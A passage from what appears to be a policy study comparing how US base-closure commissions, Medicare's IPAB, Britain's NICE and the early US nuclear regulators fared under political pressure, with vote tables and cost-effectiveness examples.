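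Members of Congress also distrusted whoever would choose the bases. Representative Richard Armey complained in 1988 that administrations of both parties had used the threat of closures to influence votes in Congress. In early 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, issued his own list of bases to close. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected it because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts, and said that only a new commission could produce a fair list. Apart from any wish to avoid blame, then, each party wanted to prevent the other from choosing.

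### How a round worked

The defence secretary appointed the first base-closure commission in 1988. In November 1990, a new law created a more elaborate procedure for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, all years without congressional elections. Congress revived the procedure with some changes for 2005. Under the 1990 law, each round followed these steps.

1. The Pentagon published its criteria before it named any base. There were eight. Four concerned military value, and the others covered the time needed for savings to exceed costs, the local economy, the capacity of local infrastructure and the environment. For the 1991 round, the Pentagon took public comments on a draft and Congress had until 15 March 1991 to reject the final version.
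2. The defence secretary proposed a single list of closures and "realignments", which move units or functions elsewhere and reduce a base's civilian staff. The government's auditors, who work for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's reasoning.
3. A commission of eight, whom the president nominated after consulting congressional leaders and the Senate confirmed, held public hearings and visited bases. It could add bases to the list or remove them.
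4. The president accepted the commission's whole list or returned it with reasons. If the president also refused the revised list, the round ended.
5. An accepted list went to Congress and took effect unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days. Nobody could amend the list.
6. The Pentagon had six years to carry out the closures. The last commission under this law went out of existence at the end of 1995, and the commission for the 2005 round also had a fixed closing date.

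The all-or-nothing vote broke up the old alliances. Suppose a list names 30 bases in 30 districts. If Congress voted on each base separately, the 30 members could support one another's exemptions and promise future help to colleagues who feared the next list. With a single vote on the whole list, they cannot save one base without saving all 30. A colleague whose base is not on the list has little reason to help them, since a new list might include it.

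The default rule also favoured closure. Before 1988, bases stayed open if Congress did nothing, whereas under the new procedure they closed. To stop a list, opponents needed a majority in both chambers and the signature of a president who had just approved it. Overriding a veto required two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House of Representatives.

The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) records ten resolutions against the five base closure lists. Five of the resolutions came to a vote, and none got more than 85 votes in favor.

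| Round | Vote on rejecting the list | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, 18 April 1989 | 43 | 381 | 10% |
| 1991 | House, 30 July 1991 | 60 | 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Senate, 20 September 1993 | 12 | 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | House, 8 September 1995 | 75 | 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | House, 27 October 2005 | 85 | 324 | 21% |

Support for rejection in the House doubled over the period but remained far too small to block the closures. The 85 members who voted to reject the list in 2005 were 34 Republicans and 51 Democrats, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 548*. The procedure suited members who lost a base, because they could fight for it in public, vote against the list and tell constituents they had done everything possible.

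Opponents also lost in court when the Supreme Court held unanimously in May 1994 that judges could not review the closure decisions. Justice David Souter, joined by three colleagues, wrote separately that Congress had meant to "bind its hands from untying a package" of closures and so could not have wanted judges to do it. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, who had argued the losing side, then proposed a law to allow review where there was evidence of fraudulent concealment, but the Senate set it aside.

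### What the lists cost, and who objected

The first four rounds of base closures produced decisions to close 97 of the country's 495 major domestic bases, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The 2005 list added 22 more, Government Executive reported in *House paves way for enactment of BRAC proposals* (2005). The chairman of the 1995 commission put job losses from the 1995 round alone at about 94,000.

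People near threatened bases paid attention. Members of Congress and other witnesses filled the commissions' hearings with objections to particular closures, and Government Executive described the 2005 round as often raucous. Opposition in Congress was nonetheless muted by the end of that round, which the Associated Press (2005) attributed partly to the removal of several major bases from the Pentagon's original list. The commission had approved 86% of the Pentagon's proposals, but its power to make exceptions let it satisfy some of the strongest objectors before Congress voted.

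The most serious challenge came from President Bill Clinton. The 1995 commission recommended closing two of the Air Force's five maintenance depots, at McClellan Air Force Base in California and Kelly Air Force Base in Texas, because all five were working at less than half their capacity. Clinton approved the list but let private firms take over the depots' work on the same sites. The plan protected about 8,700 of McClellan's 11,000 jobs for five years. In October 1996, weeks before the presidential election, Clinton told workers at Kelly that for five more years the base would have as many jobs as it would have had without the closure. Critics accused him of courting two states with many votes.

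Clinton's plan was a partial bypass in this report's terms, because the commission's decision stood in law but the plan kept much of the work where it was. The episode supports the strong claim, since Clinton intervened where a visible local loss could affect a national election. But it involved only two bases in one round. The plan also angered legislators from Georgia, Oklahoma and Utah, whose depots would have received the work. A closure list creates local winners as well as losers, and the winners had good reason to defend it.

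### Congress stops asking for lists

The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, a separate report on the agreement to hold a 2005 round, describes how opponents of further closures cited Clinton's intervention until he left office. From 1997 the Pentagon asked for new rounds every year. The Senate refused by 66 votes to 33 in 1997, by 60 to 40 in 1999 and by 63 to 35 in 2000, and opposition in the House was stronger. In September 2001 the Senate voted 53 to 47 in favour. The House resisted for weeks, until negotiators settled on one round, to be held in 2005. The new law banned schemes like Clinton's unless the commission recommended them.

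That round made another less likely. Its one-time costs rose from an expected $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of extra construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The Pentagon asked for a new round in every budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined each time. It had not asked again by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). Congress has also regularly banned a new round in its annual defence laws.

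Legislators upheld every list of base closures by a wide margin but were reluctant to order another, probably because authorising a round threatens many more members than voting on its results. Any member with a base nearby can fear that it will be listed, but most learn that they are safe once the list is published. Fear of closures also seems to have influenced Congress more than their actual effects. It kept refusing new rounds even after a 1996 study of several Californian communities by the research organisation RAND found the effects "not nearly as severe as forecasted", and government auditors later found that most affected communities were recovering.

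This makes the commissions hard to classify as survivors. Each finished its work and expired on schedule rather than being terminated. Their decisions lasted, as intended, but the power to close bases did not, because Congress had to grant it again each time and eventually stopped. BRAC therefore offers only limited evidence that an agency can keep making unpopular decisions for decades.

### IPAB's trigger and default rule

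Medicare already had an expert commission whose advice Congress could ignore, whereas IPAB's recommendations would take effect by default. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health reform, provided for fifteen full-time board members with six-year terms, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. The president had to consult the leaders of both parties in each chamber about twelve of the seats.

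The board would act only if Medicare spending grew too fast. Each year from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary calculated the average growth in spending per patient over five years: the two previous years, the current one and the next two. Call this *M*. Until 2017, the target *T* was halfway between the five-year averages of general inflation and medical inflation. Cuts were due when

*M* > *T*, where *T* = (general inflation + medical inflation) / 2.

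The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) gives the figures for 2017. Medicare spending per patient was expected to grow by an average of 2.16% a year over 2015 to 2019, based on annual rates of 2.03%, 1.11%, 0.44%, 1.51% and 5.72%, with the later years projected. The target was 2.88%, the midpoint between average general inflation (1.84%) and average medical inflation (3.91%). Spending growth was below the target, so no cuts were due. From 2018, the target would have been growth in national output per person plus one percentage point.

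If *M* had exceeded *T*, the board would have had to propose savings of a set size. The health secretary would then have put the proposal into effect on 15 August unless Congress had passed a substitute. Congress could change the cuts but not make them smaller, unless three-fifths of the Senate agreed to waive that requirement. Its one other option was a resolution to end the automatic process, which members could introduce only between 1 January and 1 February 2017. Congress could vote down a list of base closures, so on paper IPAB had the stronger protection.

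The law also barred the board from proposing to ration care, raise taxes or premiums, increase patients' share of costs, cut benefits or change who was eligible. The board could mainly propose cuts to what Medicare paid doctors, drug suppliers and private health plans. Before the act passed, the Congressional Budget Office expected the board to save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, about 0.4% of the $3.9 trillion in Medicare spending, or $60 a year for each patient.

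### An attack before any decision

The most damaging accusation against IPAB was made before the board existed. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate in 2008, wrote that Obama's health plans would lead to a "death panel" of bureaucrats who would judge whether people deserved care. The dispute came to centre on a clause in a House bill that would have let Medicare pay doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. The clause created no panel, and the final act left it out.

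IPAB was a panel of unelected members with authority over Medicare's money, so critics could apply the phrase "death panel" to it as well. Oberlander (2017), in *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities*, recounts that congressional Republicans criticised the board from the start as an instrument of rationing and alleged that it was a real-life "death panel". Democratic critics used milder language. Howard Dean, a former chairman of the Democratic National Committee, called the board "essentially a health-care rationing body" in the *Wall Street Journal*, and a writer for The Health Care Blog replied that the law expressly prohibited the board from recommending rationing. In 2014 a senator introduced the Four Rationers Repeal Act, a bill to abolish the board.

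The accusation misdescribed the law, but a more careful version deserved an answer. If Medicare pays doctors less, some may stop seeing Medicare patients, who then lose care even though nobody has rationed it. Congress had already faced this argument over fee cuts that involved no board, and the cuts had still proved politically intolerable. A 1997 formula automatically cut doctors' fees when Medicare spending grew faster than the economy. After a 4.8% cut in 2002, doctors protested, patients worried about losing their doctors, and Congress began cancelling the cuts. It scrapped the formula in 2015 (Cost and Herzberg 2017, *Failure to Launch*).

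Members of Congress began trying to abolish IPAB before it could have hurt anyone. A summary of the law by the health research organisation KFF (2011) lists repeal bills in both chambers of the Congress that created the board. A House committee issued a report on another repeal bill in March 2012, more than a year before the actuary's first spending test was due (U.S. House of Representatives, 2012). In January 2013 the House used its power over its own procedures to suspend the special rules for considering IPAB's proposals, and it did so again in 2015 and 2017. This took a simple majority and no new law, so the statute's protection of the board depended on the House's willingness to observe it.

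Obama never nominated anyone to the Medicare board. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to slow spending growth, which had not triggered any cuts and so left the board with nothing to do. Cost and Herzberg point out that the board had to write reports whether or not cuts were triggered, that Senate Republicans had said they would block nominees, and that the administration accepted a two-thirds cut in the board's funding in a 2014 budget deal. Slow spending growth made it easy to leave the seats empty, but it was not the only reason they stayed empty.

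The mechanism for cutting Medicare spending still applied while the board's seats were empty. If spending had passed the target, the health secretary would have had to write the cuts and carry them out. A power meant for an expert board with bipartisan consultation would have passed to one political appointee. After Donald Trump took office in 2017, the secretary was a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a leading Senate Democrat, introduced a repeal bill called the Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act. In November 2017 the House voted for repeal by 307 to 111, with dozens of Democrats in favor. Congress completed the repeal in a budget act in February 2018.

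### Why the lists stood and the board fell

Cost and Herzberg, who published their study at the free-market Mercatus Center, emphasize where the losers live above other factors. A closure list harms a minority of districts, and members from the other districts can outvote them. Lower payments to doctors would be felt in every district, so every member has a reason to object. In terms of the earlier inequality, a closure list made overriding the commission worthwhile in a few districts, while cuts to Medicare fees threatened to make overriding the board worthwhile almost everywhere. The history of new base-closure rounds supports this explanation, because Congress balked when all its members could still picture themselves as losers, and it took the same view of Medicare cuts.

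This fear could not last long with the commissions, because a round went from the Pentagon's list to the deadline in Congress in well under a year, and then there was no commission left to campaign against. IPAB was permanent, so its opponents could keep warning of what it might do next year, and the warning went untested as long as the board made no decisions. Carpenter's reputation theory implies that a record of good work, such as fair rulings that harmed no patients, would have protected the board, but it never had the chance to build one. Carpenter and Lewis expected politicians to wait for evidence before closing a new agency, but IPAB's opponents did not.

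The commissions also had a better claim to be fair. They used criteria that the Pentagon had published before anyone knew which bases would fail them, and auditors publicly criticised the Pentagon when its evidence was poor, as the Navy's was in 1991. Critics still complained of partisanship, but they had to address the published criteria and the audits. When Clinton departed from the 1995 list, members of Congress treated it as a breach of the rules.

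The parties' disagreements extended to IPAB's rules. Many Republicans wanted to replace Medicare's guaranteed benefits with a fixed contribution towards private insurance. The board could not consider that change, and if it had trimmed fees, it would have made the existing system more affordable. Cost and Herzberg conclude that the design favoured the Democrats' vision of Medicare. Democrats could reply that a board should not redesign a programme that Congress has chosen, and that the ban on cutting benefits protected patients. Even so, Republicans who sincerely wanted to control costs had little reason to help the board.

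Party ownership also favored the survival of the base-closure process over that of IPAB. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on the base-closure laws of 1988 and 1990, and both parties expected to gain from keeping the other from influencing the list. IPAB was created by an act that passed without a Republican vote, and it was repealed when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, the pattern Lewis found most dangerous for American agencies. Democrats were lukewarm defenders. Brookings' *IPAB Repeal Not Warranted* describes some of them as fearing the loss of Congress's own powers. By October 2017, 43 Democrats and 221 Republicans supported the House repeal bill, according to *This Unelected Board Would Have Put Seniors’ Health Care at Risk* (Morrow and Moffit, 2017).

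IPAB is one of the informative cases because its opponents made it notorious while it was harming nobody. This counts against the part of the strong claim that requires a decision to leave someone worse off, since an expected loss was enough. It is less clear that voters' attention brought the board down. Medicare matters to a great many voters, but few of them can have followed a board with no members, whereas organised interests certainly did. More than 500 organisations, including the American Medical Association, called for repeal, and the health industry spent some $500 million on lobbying in 2016, though on many matters besides this one. Because Congress had forbidden cuts to patients' benefits, the savings would have come from the groups best equipped to fight them. The "death panel" story gave those groups a public argument, but the board might have fallen to their lobbying without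 it.

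## Britain's medicines assessor and the dispute over cancer drugs

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has survived more than two decades of turning down medicines for seriously ill people, whereas Congress abolished the Medicare board before it had made a single decision. NICE assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It began work in 1999, partly to end a "postcode lottery" in which patients' access to a medicine depended on where they lived. The NHS must pay for any medicine NICE recommends, normally within three months, and most patients go without the ones it rejects.

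Ministers fund NICE and appoint its chair, but independent committees decide on each medicine. Bangor University (2026) points out that this arrangement has kept decisions about which medicines the NHS buys away from ministers for nearly three decades and acted as a check on the drug industry's prices.

### How NICE decides

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life in one number. A year in perfect health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state rated half as good counts as 0.5. The ratings of different health states come from surveys of thousands of members of the public.

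Suppose a new cancer drug gives patients eight more months of life at a quality of 0.75. The gain is 8/12 × 0.75, or half a QALY. If the drug costs £30,000 more than current treatment, then

extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £30,000 ÷ 0.5 = £60,000 per QALY.

Until 2026 the standard threshold was a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees could recommend a medicine below £20,000, weighed other factors such as uncertainty and innovation between £20,000 and £30,000, and did not consider a medicine cost-effective above £30,000. The drug in the example costs twice the upper limit, so the manufacturer would have to halve the extra cost to £15,000 to meet it. A refusal is therefore often one stage in a negotiation over price.

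The threshold exists because the NHS has a fixed budget. BMJ Group describes the threshold as a balance between the health that new medicines add and the health other patients lose when the money goes to those medicines. A NICE decision is therefore both technical and distributive. Few people can check the calculation, but it determines which patients get treatment.

Most of these decisions attract little notice. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records more than 27,000 recommendations since 1999 and 98 new medicines evaluations in the latest year. NICE (2025) says its committees recommend 91% of the medicines they evaluate, or around 70 a year, which implies about seven refusals a year.

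### Patients in the newspapers

A few decisions became famous in the mid-2000s because newspapers could illustrate them with a patient's name and photograph. The first major dispute was over Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, and began before NICE had assessed it for early-stage disease. Ann Marie Rogers, a patient in Swindon, sued her local health authority for refusing to pay for it, and the Court of Appeal ruled in her favour in April 2006. NICE recommended the drug for early breast cancer that August.

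Ann Barrett and fellow clinicians in Norwich pointed out in *How much will Herceptin really cost?* (2006) that the patients who would lose if the NHS paid for the drug could not be identified. The clinicians' hospital had a fixed budget, so money for Herceptin would have to come from other treatments, including those of other cancer patients. These patients would probably never learn why their care was worse. Patients who are refused a drug, by contrast, can be identified and know exactly whom to blame, so public pressure on NICE is mostly for approval.

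In August 2008 NICE issued draft guidance rejecting four drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and patients, charities and leading cancer specialists protested. NICE gave way in part by changing its rules. From January 2009 its committees could give extra weight to drugs that extended life by at least three months for patients who normally had less than two years to live. In practice, this let them accept costs of around £50,000 per QALY. Within a few months NICE approved one of the four drugs, sunitinib.

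The list of ways an agency can fail leaves out this kind of concession. NICE kept its powers and made the decision itself, but did so under pressure.

### A fund to get around NICE

The Conservatives promised a separate fund for cancer drugs at the 2010 election, and the coalition government they led set it up that October with £50 million. From April 2011 the Cancer Drugs Fund had £200 million a year to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. A hospital doctor could apply on behalf of a patient in England, and if the application succeeded, the patient could get the drug even if NICE had rejected it.

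The fund was an almost pure example of bypassing an agency. NICE kept publishing its assessments, but for many cancer drugs they no longer determined who got treatment. The fund also weakened NICE's position in negotiations, because a company that expected the fund to pay had less reason to lower its price.

The fund's spending rose from £175 million in 2012–13 to £416 million in 2014–15, according to the National Audit Office. The office also found in 2015 that the health service lacked the data to judge whether the fund had improved patients' outcomes.

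In *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined the 47 uses of 29 drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. Trials had shown a statistically significant survival gain for only 18 of them, with a median of 3.1 months. NICE had already rejected 26 of the uses as poor value. By 2016 the fund had cost about £1.3 billion, and Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that it had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society. Some patients surely benefited, since the largest survival gain was nearly 16 months, and a trial can end too early to detect longer survival. But the fund had not collected the evidence needed to settle the question.

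The same money could have paid for other care. A team at the University of York led by the health economist Karl Claxton estimated in 2015 that the NHS produces one more QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spends on existing services. At that rate, £1.3 billion would have bought about 100,000 QALYs.

In July 2016 the government brought the fund back under NICE's control. NICE now assesses every new cancer drug and can recommend it, refuse it, or let the fund pay for it for a limited period while doctors gather more evidence. The fund got a fixed budget of £340 million a year, and companies must repay any overspend. The bypass lasted less than six years and ended when its cost became hard to defend.

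The public may never have wanted cancer patients to have priority. For a study published in 2013, Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes asked 4,118 adults in Great Britain to divide money between groups of patients, and the respondents did not support special funding for cancer drugs. The patients in the survey were anonymous, whereas newspaper readers learned about one named patient and none of the patients who would lose care to fund her treatment. Politicians were probably responding to the newspaper coverage, since opposing a named patient would clearly have hurt them politically.

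### Ministers take control of the threshold

NICE's standard threshold survived the dispute over cancer drugs. NICE notes that no government chose to change it in the agency's first 26 years, although governments allowed higher limits for some conditions, including £100,000 to £300,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for ultra-rare diseases.

The change came through a trade negotiation. On 1 December 2025 Britain and the United States announced an agreement in principle on medicines, and the British government said NICE's threshold would rise. The Office of the United States Trade Representative published the full terms in April 2026 in *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026).

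| Subject | Starting point | Agreed term |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's standard threshold | £20,000–£30,000 per QALY | £25,000–£35,000 per QALY |
| Net price the NHS pays for newly launched medicines | Existing prices | 25% higher from April 2026 |
| Spending on new medicines | 0.3% of national output in 2026 | 0.6% by 2036 |
| Medicines' share of the NHS budget | 10% in 2026 | 12% by 2036 |
| American tariffs on British medicines | Up to 100% on patented medicines under the general policy | None until 19 January 2029, if major British companies keep to pricing agreements with Washington |

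The science minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that British medicine exports to the United States were worth more than £5 billion in 2024 (Narayan, 2026). Either government can end the arrangement with six months' notice.

When the government announced the new threshold, it had no legal power to impose it. A minister confirmed this in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). On 9 December, eight days after the announcement, the government opened a consultation on taking the power. NICE meanwhile said it would pause any assessment in which a drug failed the old threshold but might pass the new one.

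The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the 203 responses to the consultation. Of those who added written comments to the first question, 40% raised concerns about political interference. Another proposal would remove NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a ministerial direction, and 76% of respondents opposed it. Among those responding for a business, 62% objected to limiting ministers' new power to the threshold. The government went ahead with both proposals. Ministers can now set the threshold for NICE's assessments of medicines and of treatments for very rare diseases, but NICE remains responsible for its other methods.

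Parliament played little part. Ministers signed the regulations on 2 March 2026 under a procedure that keeps regulations in force unless either House votes to annul them within a set period, usually 40 days. Congress had used a similar default to protect lists of base closures from politicians, but here it helped politicians reduce an agency's independence. The regulations took effect on 24 March, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). A House of Lords committee complained that the government had not explained them adequately. Members of both Houses tabled motions to annul them, in the Lords on the last day for objections, but the motions lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April.

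A second committee, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, checks only the legal quality of regulations. It reported that ministers had made "unusual or unexpected use" of their power. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* shows that it made this criticism of only 4 of the 1,324 instruments it examined in the 2024–26 session.

### Public anger and industry pressure

The Cancer Drugs Fund fits the strong claim fairly well. NICE's refusals to recommend cancer drugs made headlines from the mid-2000s, and the political response followed in 2010, so salience rose before the attack. But the attack was mild. The same coalition government passed the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which put NICE on a firmer legal footing and extended its work to social care, while the government was ending the independence of many other public bodies.

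The argument from blame can explain this combination. Ministers could pay for a refused drug without a new law and take credit with the patient's family, while taking over the agency would have made them answerable for the next refusal. Bypassing the agency also left them with a respected body to point to when they wanted to refuse a drug.

The change to the threshold fits the claim much less well. It took more formal independence from NICE than the uproar over cancer drugs had, yet public anger hardly features in the official reasons for it. In December 2025 NICE said the change was designed to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies. The pressure came from an industry that wanted higher prices and a foreign government that could impose tariffs, which is closer to Stigler's account of organised interests than to a revolt by voters. Earlier headlines may still have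 helped, since ministers could present the change as good news for cancer patients. Narayan's statement highlighted the first two medicines that NICE recommended under the new threshold, one for a rare stomach cancer and one for brain cancer in patients as young as 12.

A less noticed part of the agreement concerned the questionnaire that NICE uses to score quality of life. The new version offers five answers to each question instead of three. Writing for the industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve patients' lives without extending them. The change also creates winners and losers, but they are much harder to identify than a patient whose drug NICE has refused.

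### Who should set the threshold

The government argues in its defence that the threshold has always been partly a policy choice. The Department of Health and Social Care calls it "a matter of public policy" that reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. Trials cannot show how much taxpayers ought to pay for a year of life, and voters have no way to remove a NICE committee as they can a minister. NICE's leaders have publicly agreed that the government should decide the level of spending in a tax-funded service, although they would find it awkward to disagree because NICE depends on ministers for money.

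The defence is strongest on the size of the budget, but the threshold also rests on a factual estimate of how much health other patients lose when the NHS spends more on medicines. If the York team's figure of £13,000 per QALY is right, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one gained from a drug costing £35,000 per QALY. Calling this a matter of policy does not reduce the loss, though ministers may decide that it is worth accepting, perhaps for the sake of exports.

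Critics have tried to draw attention to those other patients. More than 200 experts, activists and health workers called the deal a "catastrophe" in an open letter reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), and Claxton predicted that by 2033 it would have caused more excess deaths than Covid. A study in the BMJ, described in European Medical Journal's *UK-US trade deal could divert £45bn from NHS services*, estimated up to 229,000 preventable deaths in England by 2036 if the NHS receives no additional funding. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* argues that this total depends on a contested estimate of what NHS money achieves elsewhere and carries all of that estimate's uncertainty. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but a weaker reason to doubt that some patients will lose out unless the NHS gets new money to cover the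 higher prices.

The UK government says the deal will not take essential funding from frontline services. But by 19 December 2025 it had published no official estimate of the cost to the NHS, according to the Nuffield Trust (2025), a health think tank. The government's impact assessment of the new power also contains no figures, on the grounds that only a later direction to NICE would have effects. The agreed rise in medicines' share of the NHS budget reduces the share for everything else from 90% to 88%. Other services need not shrink if the whole budget grows fast enough, so the effect on them depends largely on future budgets, which have not yet been set.

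The benefits are easier to count. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year. In November 2026 the industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

The agreement also limits what later ministers can do. Britain promised not to cancel out the higher prices by demanding larger discounts or making new medicines harder to obtain, and officials from the two governments will review progress every year. Ministers justified taking control of the threshold from NICE by arguing that elected politicians should set it, but they then made a commitment to another government about its level.

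NICE's committees still decide on individual medicines, and *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, argues that the threshold's practical effect will depend largely on how the committees use their discretion in applying it. The committees have continued to make unpopular decisions. *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the makers of two rejected drugs were in talks with NICE in July 2026, after its committees had considered the drugs for a fourth time. In September, NICE's draft guidance rejected lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of infection more than daily pills do, but judged it too expensive for the benefit, according to *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for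 NHS use* (Bone, 2026).

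## Nuclear regulators in the United States

Voters who notice nuclear regulators, usually after an accident, mostly want them to be stricter, whereas public anger at NICE was nearly always about a refusal. The two nuclear regulators the United States has had are the closest precedent for a body that governs a powerful technology with military uses. Congress broke up the first, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1974. The second, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), survived the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. Its independence came under much greater threat in 2025, when there had been no accident, than it did after that one.

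### A commission that worked in secret

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. Five civilians ran it, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Only the government could own reactors or their fuel, and most information about either was secret unless the commission released it.

Dull decisions escape attention because voters don't bother to read about them, but secrecy prevents voters from reacting even to decisions they would care about. Secrecy can therefore protect decisions that would cause uproar if people knew of them, which may matter for AI security decisions too. This protection ends when the secret gets out, and people then resent the concealment as well as the decision.

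In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled almost all nuclear matters. It had nine members from each chamber, and the AEC had to keep it fully informed. Other legislators did not see the same classified information and usually deferred to the committee. The committee was the AEC's main overseer, but it was also the agency's main ally because it wanted nuclear power to succeed.

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1955, one commissioner worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a group that favours more nuclear power.

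The two tasks soon conflicted over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of utilities wanted to build about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to conclude that it would run safely. The AEC withheld their report from both the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that works on advanced reactors. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the commission then issued a conditional permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee in law, making its reports public and requiring hearings on licence applications.

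### How attention broke the closed circle

Political scientists use the term "iron triangle" for an agency, an industry and a congressional committee that help one another and keep outsiders away. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) applies the term to the Atomic Energy Commission, the electric utilities and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made the triangle's collapse the main case in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly and argue that it needs a supporting idea as well as friendly institutions. The idea in this case was that nuclear power would provide almost free electricity. As long as most people believed it, outsiders had little reason to interfere.

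To test the argument, Baumgartner and Jones measured how much attention nuclear power received and whether it was favorable. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for the book, lists their sources, which include *The New York Times*, records of Congress and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines. Baumgartner and Jones counted the magazine articles on nuclear power each year and judged from the titles whether each was good or bad news for the industry. They also counted congressional hearings and recorded which committees held them and whether the tone was critical. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, later extended this method to many other issues.

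The results depend heavily on the tone of coverage, which a simple count of articles does not measure. Nuclear power got plenty of coverage in the 1950s, most of it favourable, but by about the end of the 1960s unfavourable titles outnumbered favourable ones. Congressional hearings then became more frequent and more critical, and committees other than the Joint Committee began to hold them. Most of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident cannot have caused it.

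Baumgartner and Jones use positive feedback to explain how a policy circle that had lasted two decades could collapse within a few years. Critics who failed to persuade the Joint Committee took their case to courts, state governments and other committees, where the AEC had fewer allies. Each new dispute produced more coverage, which drew in more officials who saw something to gain.

This account modifies the strong claim, because attention had also created the circle. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm, in which governments set up institutions to support a promising technology, from waves of criticism, in which opponents dismantle them. In the 1950s, *v* in the earlier inequality was negative and high visibility did not endanger the AEC, because a politician who attacked it would have been attacking cheap power and national prestige.

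Like newspaper coverage, however, magazine titles are only a loose guide to issue salience. Polls taken just before the 1979 accident found that 53% of people approved of building more plants and 29% were opposed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. This conflicts with Baumgartner and Jones's claim, in their proposal, that Americans were firmly convinced by the mid-1970s that nuclear power was dangerous. The AEC had already been gone for four years when the accident happened, so the attention that led to its abolition probably came mostly from activists, scientists, judges and legislators, with the general public following later.

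### From fallout to the 1974 split

The AEC's reputation first suffered over weapons testing. It tested bombs in the open air and assured the public that the fallout was harmless, but an American test in the Pacific in 1954 exposed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to dangerous radiation. Scientists began to dispute the AEC's assurances in public. A treaty moved American tests underground in 1963, but by then many people feared radiation and doubted the agency, which was also licensing reactors.

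Licensing became a source of trouble as reactor orders rose in the 1960s. Longstreth and colleagues report that the caseload grew sixfold while the staff grew by only half. The average time to get a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Over the same four years, the number of contested hearings with a major intervention by opponents rose from one to nine. Utilities complained that the AEC was too slow and critics complained that it was too lax, so it was losing support from both.

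The most damaging dispute concerned emergency core cooling, the equipment that keeps a reactor from overheating if it loses its normal cooling water. Between January 1972 and July 1973, the AEC held about six months of public hearing sessions on its proposed rules. Critics used them to question the agency's experts, some of whom had doubts too. Newspaper readers who could not judge the engineering could still see that the engineers disagreed, so the public had less reason to defer to the AEC even though the subject was as complex as before.

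Judges also became less deferential to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Supreme Court had upheld the Fermi 1 permit in 1961, but in the early 1970s a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission had to carry out a full environmental analysis for every licensing decision. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to each decision then pending.

President Gerald Ford signed the law that ended the AEC on 11 October 1974. Its two successors began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the promotion of nuclear power. That administration became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year.

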